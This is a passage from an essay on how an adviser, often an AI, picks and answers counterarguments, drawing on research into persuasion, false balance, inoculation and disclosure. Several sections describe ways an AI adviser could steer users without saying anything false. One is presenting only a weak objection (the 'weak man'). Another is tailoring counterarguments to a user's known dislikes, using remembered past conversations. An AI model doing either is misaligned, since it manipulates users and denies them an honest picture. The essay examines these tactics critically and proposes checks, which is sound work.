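- Waiting: later governments will have 200 years and better technology, so the yearly chance could easily be 1%.
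- Duty: a government owes more to the people who pay for it and depend on it.
- The child: a four-year-old died last winter because the nearest doctor was two hours away.
- Clay: an old survey suggests that the site sits on clay, which would keep the leak out of the drinking water.

The table ranks these invented arguments from 1 (strongest) to 4.

| Argument | Best logic | Persuades this official | Matters to supporters | Changes the decision if true |
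|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Duty | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| The child | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Clay | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The argument for waiting has the best logic because its premise is plausible and the rest is arithmetic, but to this official it sounds like an excuse for leaving a mess. The child's death moves a former rural doctor most, but it shouldn't change the decision because the 1,000 lives already include children like this one. Supporters care most about the duty argument, which reverses the advice only if the official owes present citizens about 1.8 times as much as future ones. If the clay argument is true, sealing the site saves nobody.

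The last column ignores how likely each argument is to be true. The adviser can correct for this by multiplying that probability by the number of extra lives the official would save by switching to the clinics. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the site sits on clay and a 30% chance that the yearly chance of a clean-up is 1%, in which case sealing saves only 670 lives:

$$\text{clay: } 0.05 \times (1000 - 0) = 50 \qquad \text{waiting: } 0.30 \times (1000 - 670) \approx 100$$

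Waiting now ranks above clay. If the official has time for only one argument about the facts, this calculation is a good way to choose it. It doesn't work for duty, because no survey can measure how likely a moral claim is to be true. The adviser can still give the figure of 1.8 and let the official judge.

Persuasiveness is the hardest criterion to defend. The story of the child might offset the adviser's influence more than any other argument, and the net shift would then look better, but the official would have learned nothing relevant to the choice.

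### How well people and models judge strength

Computer scientists have tried to automate the search for the best counterargument. Wachsmuth, Syed and Stein (2018), in *Retrieval of the Best Counterargument without Prior Topic Knowledge*, collected 6,753 pairs of arguments and counterarguments from idebate.org, a website that sets out both sides of public debates. One argument is that law-abiding people deserve guns to protect their families at home. The counterargument is that no amount of property is worth a life, and that burglars who expect armed homeowners are more likely to carry weapons.

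Wachsmuth and colleagues guessed that the best counterargument covers the same aspects of a topic but takes the opposite side, so their program looks for arguments similar to the original in topic and dissimilar in stance. It needs no prior knowledge of the topic. Among the opposing arguments in the same debate, 7.6 on average, it ranked the right one first 60.3% of the time, compared with about 13% for random guessing. With all 2,801 arguments in the test set as candidates, it ranked the right one first 32.4% of the time.

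However, the researchers treated the counter that the website printed beside the argument as the right answer, assuming it was the best one available. The program is good at finding a direct reply, but a direct reply isn't always the strongest objection. The program could easily miss an objection that raises a new consideration, such as the clay under the waste site, because that objection may share few words with the advice.

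People don't give a clear answer either. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (2026), two experts read pairs of legal arguments for the same side and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs (56%), while random choices would agree on about half. Readers in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) also agreed 56% of the time about which of two arguments was more persuasive.

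Language models do about as well as people on this task. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a model agreed with the majority of readers 72% of the time, while individual readers agreed with each other 56% of the time. That 16-point gap overstates the model's advantage, because a majority's judgments are less erratic than an individual's. On average, 65% of readers were in the majority, so the model's advantage was closer to 7 points.

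*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that a model with 31 billion parameters agreed with each of three experts about as closely as the experts agreed with one another. But swapping the order of the two arguments changed the model's choice in 16.6% of pairs that people had rated almost equally, and in 2.6% of pairs where people had the clearest preference. An adviser that uses a model as a judge should therefore show it each pair in both orders and treat a changed choice as a tie.

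To rank more than two arguments, the adviser can combine many paired comparisons. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, did this with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each argument a strength *s* and predicts how often it will beat another:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

An argument with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 in three-quarters of comparisons. Ocampo and colleagues had 12 open models compare arguments on logic, rhetoric and dialectic (how far an argument helps to settle the dispute). The best model agreed moderately with people, scoring 0.493 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The waste-site example suggests ranking arguments separately on each quality, because a combined score would hide that different arguments win on different qualities.

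Model judges can also rate arguments differently from experts. In the legal test, the two experts and the model judges all rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, but neither expert ranked them last. An adviser that lets a model choose the "strongest" argument may therefore select for qualities that a knowledgeable person would ignore. Asking the judge to reason before it scores should help somewhat. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) tested 23 models on debate speeches and reports that reasoning first generally brought their ratings closer to people's, especially for stronger models.

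### People rate agreeable arguments as stronger

Some disagreement about an argument's strength comes from what people already believe. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) ran two experiments with 126 and 136 students, who rated four arguments for and four against gun control or affirmative action. The researchers took the arguments from campaign groups and political parties, edited them to similar length and complexity, and repeatedly told the students to set their feelings aside and rate the arguments fairly.

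Students still rated arguments for their own side as stronger. The bias was clearest among those who knew the most about politics or felt most strongly about the issue, and weak or absent among those who knew or cared least. Knowledgeable and committed students also spent 25% to 50% longer on arguments they disagreed with. When Taber and Lodge asked students in the second experiment to list their thoughts, most of those about opposing arguments were criticisms.

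PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* describes newer experiments in which an argument's agreement with a person's beliefs affected ratings about three times as much as its quality did.

This bias can be rational. Taber and Lodge point out that someone who has thought carefully about an issue may have good reason to trust that thinking over a new argument, especially one from a political opponent. But they add that a person who reinterprets every new argument to fit an existing view can't learn from any of them.

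An expert who recommends one option is probably a poor judge of the best case for the other. Letting readers choose has a similar problem. When Taber and Lodge let students pick which arguments to read, the most knowledgeable students took 70% to 75% of their arguments from groups on their own side.

### Steering without saying anything false

In *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006), the philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin described how a critic can steer an audience by selecting which opponents to answer. As *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008) explains, a critic can misrepresent an opponent's argument, but also the state of a debate, by choosing a weak opponent to answer. Aikin and John Casey later called the second tactic the "weak man".

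*Don't Feed The Trolls* gives the example of locavorism, the practice of eating food from nearby farms. Its supporters say it needs less fertiliser made from petroleum, avoids long-distance transport and sustains local farms. A critic shows that the savings in transport fuel are tiny and dismisses the whole movement. The critic may be right about the fuel but has not answered the other two reasons.

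The adviser could do the same to the official:

> The strongest argument against sealing the site is that it may sit on clay, which would contain the leak. However, two newer surveys found sand.

Both sentences could be accurate, and the adviser could defend the word "strongest" by pointing to the last column of the table. But the official would probably conclude that the case for the clinics had failed, without hearing about waiting or duty.

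An adviser can also steer a reader by choosing an argument the reader will dislike. Suppose some supporters also say that the clinics would win votes in the valley, and the adviser knows that this official despises decisions made to win votes. Presenting that argument as the case for the clinics could make the official less willing to build them. An AI adviser that remembers earlier conversations could tailor its counterarguments this way, just as it could tailor its framings. Developers could check for this by asking the same question from accounts with different stated politics and comparing the counterarguments each receives.

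Answering a weak argument can be reasonable. Aikin and Casey give the example of someone who starts a discussion of same-sex marriage by dismissing a blogger's claim that it would let him marry his turtle. This rebuts a bad argument without suggesting that the other side has nothing better. Answering a weak argument becomes a fallacy when the speaker uses the refutation to close the discussion too early or to make opponents look incompetent. So the adviser may answer the clay argument as long as it also says that there are better ones.

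Readers judge people more harshly when they can see them misrepresenting an opponent. Younis (2026), in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, ran three experiments with 200 people each, in which two speakers disagreed about which charity deserved a donation. When the second speaker distorted what the first had said, people rated that speaker almost 0.4 points less trustworthy on a seven-point scale and the reply about 0.7 points less reasonable. The distortion did not significantly affect how persuasive they found the speaker or which charity they chose.

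An adviser might face an even smaller penalty, because participants in these experiments had just read the original argument, while someone who asks for advice often hasn't heard the other side. Aikin and Casey (2017) observe in *Straw man* that people can detect a misrepresentation only if they know the correct version. A weak man is even harder to spot, since each argument presented may be reported accurately.

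An adviser can also err in the opposite direction, by building an iron man. In one of Aikin and Casey's examples, the US congressman Eric Cantor denied on television that President Reagan had ever raised taxes, and the interviewer pointed out that he had. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing that Reagan had cut taxes overall. This claim was much more defensible, but it wasn't what Cantor had said, and it made the interviewer's accurate correction look like a mistake. An adviser who improves a bad argument can discredit the people who were right to reject it.

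### When the evidence is lopsided

A strong case for a badly supported claim can mislead people even if the adviser says how likely the claim is to be true. Critics of journalism call this false balance, as when a report gives equal time to a climate scientist and someone who denies that humans are warming the planet.

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed 393 Americans how a panel of leading economists had voted on an economic statement. One statement was that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards, and 93% of the economists agreed with it while 2% disagreed. Some participants saw only the percentages, while others also read a short comment from one economist on each side.

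The comments made people perceive less agreement on statements that nearly all the economists supported, even though people could see the exact percentages. People who read the comments were also less likely to say that the economists agreed enough on these statements to guide government policy. On statements that divided the economists, the comments made little difference.

Koehler found a similar effect in three experiments with film reviews, where one very positive and one very negative excerpt made it harder for people to tell acclaimed films from mediocre ones. The effect was about 0.3 standard deviations in the first two experiments and 0.59 in the third, which made people pay attention to each excerpt by having them rate it. This is worrying for steelmen, because a well-written one should hold attention better than a single sentence from a critic.

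Koehler suggests several explanations. People may fail to allow for how a comment was selected, just as viewers of an interview with a cruel prison guard generalise to other guards even when they know that the guard is unusual. Seeing one expert on each side may also lead people to think that experts are evenly split, or the conflict may make them feel unsure. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, and they measured how far people thought the experts agreed rather than what people decided to do.

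The usual reply is to state the weight of evidence beside the argument, and both the BBC and the American broadcaster NPR have adopted versions of this policy. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting* describes research in which a statement emphasising the expert consensus reduced the weight readers gave to climate deniers. Earlier studies that Koehler reviews also found that such statements weaken the effect of false balance, though some found that vague ones don't remove it entirely. In research on the supposed link between vaccines and autism, numbers worked better alongside a photograph of scientists who held the majority view.

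Koehler's results show that some distortion can remain even when readers see exact numbers. The results don't show how much the numbers helped, because no group read the comments without the numbers.

The adviser should therefore state the weight of evidence in the same passage as the argument, in words that are hard to skip. For the clay argument, it might write: "Of 50 geologists who reviewed the surveys, 47 expect the leak to reach the drinking water. The other three think that clay will stop it, for this reason." Koehler also proposes testing whether it helps to show comments in proportion to the number of experts on each side.

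Claims about duty need different treatment from factual claims, because agreement among voters or philosophers about what a government owes its citizens is much weaker evidence than agreement among geologists about what lies underground. The adviser can say how strong the evidence is for any factual premises in a moral argument, but it shouldn't use the number of people who accept the moral claim to make that claim look settled.

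### Who should choose?

The simplest safeguard is for the adviser to publish its selection rule. It might promise to show the argument with the highest product of probability and lives at stake, as in the calculation for clay and waiting. If the adviser is an AI, outsiders can partly check this rule by telling it to assume the argument is true and seeing whether its recommendation changes. A promise to show the "most convincing" argument would be harder to check because readers often disagree. But the adviser still estimates the probabilities, so it could hide the waiting argument by rating it as very unlikely.

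An adviser can avoid choosing a single strongest argument by showing one for each criterion and labelling each. The official would see that waiting has the best logic and that duty matters most to supporters. However, the answer would be longer and may include an argument, such as the child's death, that the adviser knows shouldn't change the decision. For most questions, it would be reasonable to drop persuasiveness as a criterion and keep the other three.

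People who hold the opposing view can make the choice instead, and there is some evidence that they write better counterarguments. *Impact of Argument Type and Concerns in Argumentation with a Chatbot* (2019) asked ten meat eaters and ten vegetarians to counter each of six popular arguments for eating meat. Participants then voted for the counterarguments that communicated their message best, and a vegetarian had written the winner every time. The winners weren't necessarily the most convincing, though, because participants weren't voting on that. Supporters of a view may also choose the argument that unites them over the one that would change an outsider's mind. In the waste-site example, they would pick the argument about duty, and the official wouldn't hear the one about waiting.

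A citizens' panel has less of a stake in the answer. In 2010, Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review began using panels to help voters with ballot measures. According to the Scholars Strategy Network, 20 to 24 randomly selected citizens spend three to five days questioning the claims about a measure, hearing expert witnesses and meeting in small groups. They then write a statement that goes to every registered voter in the official pamphlet.

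The largest test of these statements, *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023), pooled experiments on 13 reviews from 2010 to 2018, with 10,872 voters and 82 factual claims. Reading a statement improved voters' knowledge, especially among people with more faith in deliberation. There was little sign that voters accepted only the facts that suited their side, a more encouraging result than Taber and Lodge's work would suggest. The source may explain the difference, since a statement by fellow citizens probably provokes less resistance than an argument from a campaign group.

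The statements can also change votes. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens’ Initiative Review* reports an online experiment in which reading a statement about a criminal justice measure affected how voters weighed competing values and how they planned to vote. According to Gastil, reading it increased opposition to the measure. This net shift doesn't by itself show an improvement. The gains in knowledge suggest that voters were better informed, but the experiments didn't test whether a panel picks stronger arguments than an adviser or a group of supporters would.

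A panel can't meet for several days each time a user asks a chatbot a question, but it could write the rule for choosing the strongest counterargument for a common type of question and inspect a sample of the answers. Supporters of each view would still supply the arguments, so the adviser would control neither the list of arguments nor the rule for choosing from it.

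## Answering the counterargument or leaving it standing

An adviser that raises an objection to its own advice has to decide whether to answer it. Suppose the adviser that recommends sealing the waste site mentions that later governments will have 200 years to deal with it, then explains why they probably won't. The explanation may be correct, and the official may need it. But the official then sees the objection only alongside the adviser's rebuttal, which can make the advice more convincing than if the adviser had never mentioned the objection. *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that audits persuasive text for 15 kinds of cue, including urgency, propaganda, and acknowledging and refuting the opponent's view. So if a developer adds an objection and a rebuttal for balance, the answer could score higher for persuasion.

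Researchers call a message two-sided if it favours one side and also mentions the other. It is refutational if it answers the other side and non-refutational if it doesn't.

### What experiments on two-sided messages found

During the Second World War, psychologists working for the US Army tried to convince soldiers that Japan would fight on long after Germany's defeat. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield (1949), in *Experiments on Mass Communication*, compared two radio talks. One gave only reasons to expect a long war, such as the distances involved, while the other also mentioned reasons to expect a short one, such as American strength at sea. On average, the talks changed opinions about equally. But the two-sided talk worked better on soldiers who had expected a short war and on those who had finished high school, and the one-sided talk worked better on the rest. (Both talks predicted at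 least two more years of war after Germany's surrender. Japan surrendered in about three months, so the more persuasive talk was simply better at misleading people.)

Later research didn't support the idea of matching the message to the audience. In a 1999 meta-analysis, O'Keefe found that whether a two-sided message persuaded people more than a one-sided one depended on whether it answered the objection, and little on people's education or initial position. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) gives the averages as correlations, where a positive number means that the two-sided message was more persuasive. The correlation was 0.08 across 42 studies of refutational messages, which answer the objection, and −0.05 across 65 studies of non-refutational ones. This is probably because an unanswered objection gives readers a reason to reject the advice. *Testing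 a model of message sidedness* reports the same ranking in an experiment with 17 messages, with refutational messages first and non-refutational ones last.

These effects are small. On a persuasion scale with the same spread as IQ scores, answering an objection would add about 2.4 points compared with never mentioning it, and raising it without answering it would subtract about 1.5.

They also point in opposite directions, so combining them hides both:

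$$\frac{42 \times 0.08 + 65 \times (-0.05)}{107} \approx 0.001$$

O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed all 107 studies together and found an average effect of −0.002. On average, answering the counterargument increases an adviser's influence and leaving it standing reduces it, so a developer who saw only the combined figure might wrongly conclude that adding a counterargument has no effect.

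O'Keefe and Hoeken also calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result of a similar new study should usually fall, of −0.277 to 0.273. That is wide enough that a particular two-sided message could be clearly more or clearly less persuasive than its one-sided version. The averages are therefore a reason to be suspicious of rebuttals, but a developer can't use them to predict the effect of a specific adviser's rebuttals.

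### Credibility and persuasion can come apart

O'Keefe's meta-analysis also covers credibility, meaning how much people trust the message or its source. The table compares each kind of two-sided message with one-sided messages.

| Topic | Objection | Credibility | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not advertising | Answered | Higher | Higher |
| Not advertising | Unanswered | No significant difference | Lower |
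| Advertising | Answered | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Advertising | Unanswered | Higher | No significant difference |

The meta-analyses disagree about parts of this. Allen (1991), as Gong and colleagues summarise it, found non-refutational messages consistently less persuasive than one-sided ones, but O'Keefe found no such disadvantage in advertising. Eisend (2006), who studied only advertising, found that two-sided advertisements were more credible. *The impact of refutation on credibility* also cites Eisend for the view that refuting the objection adds credibility, which O'Keefe did not find for advertisements. The evidence on that last point is weak on both sides. O'Keefe had few studies of refutational advertisements, and O'Keefe and Hoeken left Eisend's analysis out of their review because it included more than one result from the same participants.

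The usual explanation for the advertising results is that people consider why a speaker is saying something. If someone praises a car, we assume the car is good until we learn that the person is selling it. A seller who admits a flaw seems to be motivated partly by honesty, so their praise becomes more believable.

*When transparency pays off* (Hernandez, Costa Filho and Strano) found in three experiments that two-sided advertisements increased credibility and purchase intentions only among people who were more sceptical of advertising. These people trusted the two-sided advertisements as much as less sceptical people did. Two-sided advertisements usually concede minor drawbacks and praise the product on the attributes that matter more. The finding is good news for honest sellers, but it is a warning to anyone relying on users' scepticism to limit an adviser's influence, because admitting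 a minor drawback may remove that scepticism.

The effect also depends on whether the admission looks voluntary. In an experiment reported in *The impact of refutation on credibility*, 853 Belgian teenagers read messages against binge drinking or marijuana. Every message included one argument in favour of the habit, and half the messages refuted it. With factual arguments against binge drinking, refutation raised the credibility of the source from 4.83 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. With emotional arguments, it made no significant difference. For marijuana, refutation had a smaller effect, and only on the credibility of the emotional message. The paper's explanation is that everyone expects to hear both sides about marijuana, so mentioning the other side doesn't look voluntary.

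If that is right, requiring every AI adviser to include an objection might also help by teaching users that the objection is compulsory, so that they stop treating it as a sign of honesty. But credibility is only loosely connected to what people do. Among the teenagers, its correlation with the intention to drink or use marijuana was −0.07.

### How a rebuttal can protect advice from later objections

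The studies so far mostly measured persuasion straight after people read a message. A rebuttal can also affect how people respond to arguments they hear later. The psychologist William McGuire proposed this in the early 1960s and called it inoculation, by analogy with a vaccine that contains a weakened virus. The process has four steps:

1. A person holds a belief but has rarely had to defend it. McGuire used beliefs that almost nobody questioned, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal.
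2. The person reads a weakened argument against the belief, and realises that the belief is open to attack.
3. The person reads a refutation of that argument, which supplies a ready answer and may prompt the person to think of others.
4. When the person later hears a full-strength attack, it changes their mind less than it otherwise would.

Papageorgis and McGuire (1961) found that refuting some arguments against a belief also made people more resistant to other arguments against it.

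Banas and Rains (2010), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory*, combined 54 tests. Inoculated people resisted the later attack more than people who had received no message, by 0.43 standard deviations. The average inoculated person resisted more than about two-thirds of people who had received no message. Compared with people who had read only arguments supporting the belief, the advantage was 0.22 standard deviations. The smaller number is the better guide to what a refuted objection adds to one-sided advice, since such advice is itself a set of supporting arguments. Banas and Rains also found that refuting different arguments from those in the attack worked about as well as refuting the same ones.

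This makes the weak-man tactic more worrying. If the adviser refutes only the clay argument, the official sees one objection to sealing the site fail. The official may then be slower to accept the better argument about waiting when a supporter of the clinics makes it later, even though the adviser never mentioned waiting. A test that asked the official for a decision straight after the advice would miss this effect.

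The effect may not be this neat. McGuire's participants already held the beliefs he was protecting, while someone asking for advice may have no view yet. His theory also implies that an objection can be too weak to work, because it has to make people feel that their belief is threatened. Banas and Rains cast some doubt on this, since they found no significant increase in resistance when the threat was greater. So it is unclear how weak an objection can be and still inoculate people.

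Resistance can also be good. Researchers use inoculation to prepare people for misinformation, and a patient who has heard a sound answer to a common vaccine myth is better off for resisting the next one. But the same method also protects bad advice, and the adviser chooses which objection to refute. A user who hears only the weakest objection answered may become just as confident as one who hears the strongest answered, without the same reason to be.

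### The ChatGPT bias-warning experiment

Refuting an objection may make an adviser look fair, so it matters how much an AI's persuasiveness depends on looking fair. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this by making ChatGPT look unfair. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control has the benefits its supporters expect or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view and remain truthful.

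Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen. A second group read that ChatGPT has biases that AI companies try to correct, without being told which way they lean. The other two groups read that its training data favoured sources aligned with the party they opposed. The stronger warning added details about the politics of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of him with Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi, whichever belonged to the opposing party.

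Without a warning, people's agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86:

$$\frac{1.20 - 0.86}{1.20} \approx 28\%$$

The 95% interval for this reduction runs from 16% to 40%. The milder warning reduced persuasion by 23%. Without a warning, 34.4% of people completely abandoned their original view, compared with 22.1% after the stronger warning.

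People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more than the blank-screen group, and there was little sign that they dismissed what ChatGPT told them. DiGiuseppe and Robison had thought that warned people might stop paying attention.

DiGiuseppe and Robison suggest that conversations with AI may be persuasive partly because people see the AI as neutral. If so, an adviser could gain influence by showing the other side's argument, because this makes it look neutral, whatever its advice is like. The experiment is consistent with this but doesn't show it, because it made ChatGPT look less neutral than usual, not more neutral. Most people in the blank-screen group had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics, so a show of balance may have had little distrust to remove. No group saw ChatGPT present a counterargument, either.

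The warnings also told people that the system favoured their political opponents, which goes beyond removing an impression of neutrality. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the note about biases in general did. People may have been defending their party, in which case we could infer little from the result about advice on surgery or pensions.

Even after the stronger warning, ChatGPT kept about 72% of its effect, so most of its persuasiveness did not depend on people thinking it was politically neutral. The persuasion that the warning prevented would have moved people towards the economists' consensus. A remedy that makes users distrust an adviser in general will reduce the influence of its good advice as well as its bad advice.

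### Three ways to handle the reply

An adviser can leave the objection unanswered, answer it and label the answer as its own opinion, or add a further response from people who hold the other view. For the waste site, the longest version might read:

> Some people would build the clinics first, because later governments will have 200 years and better technology to clean up the site. The clinics save more lives if the chance of a clean-up is above about 0.8% a year. I think it is nearer 0.5%, because governments rarely pay to clean up a site that isn't leaking yet. Supporters of the clinics answer that clean-up will get cheaper, and that a government needs to act only once in those 200 years.

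Stopping after the second sentence leaves the objection unanswered. Research on two-sided messages suggests that, outside advertising, this version is the most likely to reduce the adviser's influence, though the average effect is small. It also leaves the official with a question to investigate. However, it suits only objections that depend on a judgement or an open question. An adviser that mentions the clay argument but not the two surveys that found sand is misinforming the official.

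An adviser who leaves users to weigh the arguments also assumes that they will do so. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* describes many studies in which people who thought harder about a message became more sensitive to the quality of its arguments. The official has a reason to think hard about the waste site, but someone choosing a phone contract might take an unanswered objection as a sign that the adviser doesn't know.

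If the adviser stops after the third sentence, the official gets a labelled reply. The label separates the adviser's judgement from the facts, so the official knows which part to question. I don't expect the label to remove the reply's persuasive effect, because readers of a health campaign know which side it is on, and rebuttals still persuade them.

The wording should still be plain, since "my opinion" tells the official more than "on balance".

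The full version ends with the other side's reply, so that the official doesn't think the adviser has settled the matter. As with a steelman, supporters of the clinics should write or check that reply. A good place to end the exchange is where the two sides disagree about something the user can look into or decide, such as the yearly chance of a clean-up.

The meta-analyses only compare one-sided messages with messages that raise objections and either answer them or leave them unanswered, so they give no direct evidence on labelled replies or further responses. Until someone tests those designs, a cautious default would be to correct factual errors in the objection, leave matters of judgement unanswered, and give the adviser's reply when the user asks for it.

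## Disclosing what the advice leaves out

An adviser can raise an objection to its own advice and answer it honestly, yet still mislead the official by never mentioning who buried the waste. The official might notice a false claim because it conflicts with something they already know, but an omission gives them nothing to check. Psychologists call the failure to notice such gaps omission neglect.

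According to *Communicating health risk in chronic kidney disease* (Caton, Aird and colleagues, 2024), many kidney patients want to know their prognosis, but doctors are often reluctant to give it, partly because they don't want to take away hope. In one study the review cites, 77% of patients disagreed with their kidney specialist about their prognosis, which suggests that most of them overestimated their chance of survival. Patients who overestimate it may choose an invasive treatment that is unlikely to help.

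### The car that won't start

In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. Students looked at a diagram called a fault tree, which sorted the causes of a car failing to start into branches. One group saw the full tree, which had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief, plus one for "all other problems". Two other groups saw a tree with three of the named branches missing. Everyone read that the named branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities, and then estimated what share of starting failures each branch caused.

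If people allowed for the missing branches, they would move the weight of those branches to "other". The table compares the weight they gave "other" with the weight they should have given it, judging by the answers of people who saw the full tree. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Group | Missing branches | "Other" should be | "Other" was | Missing weight moved to "other" |
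|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as everyone else. Judging by the last column, they seem to have done somewhat better, but the groups were small. In a second study, people who saw an incomplete tree also thought starting failures were less common. So an adviser who lists three of the six ways a waste site can leak may make a leak seem less likely overall.

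Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. The missing causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure which causes belong under "other", or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main ones. The last would be the most worrying for advice, because people would be least likely to notice what an adviser left out when they trusted that adviser.

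### Knowing that there is another side

People might do better if they knew exactly what kind of information was missing. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave 137 students summaries of six legal disputes. In one, a drugstore had a union representative arrested for trespassing, and he sued for false arrest. Some students read the background and one side's arguments, while others read both sides' arguments. They all predicted how many of 20 people who had read both sides would favour the plaintiff.

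The researchers made the task about as easy as they could. They repeatedly told students in the instructions that the 20 had read more, and the other side's arguments were easy to guess because they added no facts to the background. Still, students who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, while those who read only the defendant's predicted 9.5. When 203 other students watched actors deliver longer arguments on video, the difference grew from 2.8 votes to 4.9.

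Students who had heard one side were also slightly more confident than those who had heard both, although they were generally less accurate. They were probably more confident because they had heard a coherent story with nothing to contradict it. The bias was largest when both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments, which is also when someone is most likely to want advice.

### Warning that the advice is incomplete

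The simplest disclosure, a general warning such as "This advice may not cover everything," seems to do very little. The students in both sets of experiments had a warning like this, and Brenner's students had a much more explicit one.

Warnings about manipulation can fail too. Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions on topics such as the US population. They first saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the suggestion's source may have wanted them to answer "one way or another", and others that the source wanted a high answer, or a low one. The suggestions strongly influenced their answers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference. But each combination of suggestion and warning had only about 14 students, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

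The evidence on AI is similar. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of how people handle plausible but false statements from AI systems. In one, medical students who read that ChatGPT can make mistakes relied on its diagnostic advice about as much as those who saw no warning. In another, interventions that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general, but didn't significantly reduce the influence of specific AI-generated falsehoods. A developer who measured only trust would have thought those interventions worked. These studies are about errors. Omissions are harder to spot, so a general warning will probably do even less to offset them.

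### Declaring an interest

An adviser can also disclose why its advice might be slanted. A broker might mention a commission, or a chatbot might say that its maker sells equipment for sealing waste sites. This suggests which way the official should correct for the slant, but it doesn't reveal what the advice left out.

The main experiment in Cain's dissertation, which Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) published under the same title, tested this with 147 students and six jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed the value. Estimators and some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, while other advisers earned more when it was too high. In one of the groups with this conflict of interest, estimators also saw a note in large bold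 type disclosing how the adviser was paid.

| Average | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4.00. Estimators trusted the suggestions less, and the gap between suggestion and guess grew by about $2.50, but this wasn't enough to offset the extra exaggeration. The average guess after disclosure was close to the jars' true average of $18.16, but individual guesses were further from the truth than they were without disclosure. People tended to underestimate the jars, so some of the exaggeration happened to offset that error.

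The researchers suggest that advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected listeners to discount the advice and wanted to compensate, or because they felt less guilty once listeners had been warned. In later experiments, people did judge biased advice less unethical when a disclosure came first.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, repeated the test with house prices, which people can estimate better. Sunita Sah, who has worked with Cain and Loewenstein, replicated that study in 2019 and again found that disclosure made the advice more biased. But she found little or no support for effects on the people advised, such as less accurate estimates, and says the same was true of the original study. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), however, report in *The Limits of Transparency* that the people advised in the original study earned less after disclosure.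 It is therefore less certain that disclosure harms the people advised than that it makes the advice more biased.

### Distrusting advice and following it anyway

Disclosure can make people trust an adviser less but follow the advice more often. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, describes a man on a ferry from Long Island to Connecticut who offered passengers a choice between $5 and a lottery ticket worth less than that on average. When he made no recommendation, 8% chose the lottery, and when he recommended it, 20% did. When he added that he would get a bonus if they chose the lottery, 42% did, although they trusted him less.

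Passengers said they didn't want to imply that he was biased or to cost him his bonus. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The burden of disclosure*, found similar pressure in six experiments. In one, advisers earned a reward only if the other person chose the worse of two lotteries. When advisers disclosed this incentive, 81% of people followed the bad recommendation, compared with 52% when they didn't.

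Disclosing a bias sometimes increases trust. Some surgeons tell patients with prostate cancer that, as surgeons, they are biased towards surgery. In more than 250 recorded consultations, 71% of patients who heard this later had surgery, compared with 26% of those who didn't. The surgeons who disclosed their bias may have differed in other ways, so an experiment with actors provides better evidence of the effect. It found that disclosure raised the share choosing surgery from 65% to 74%, apparently because it made the surgeon sound more expert.

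### When disclosure helped

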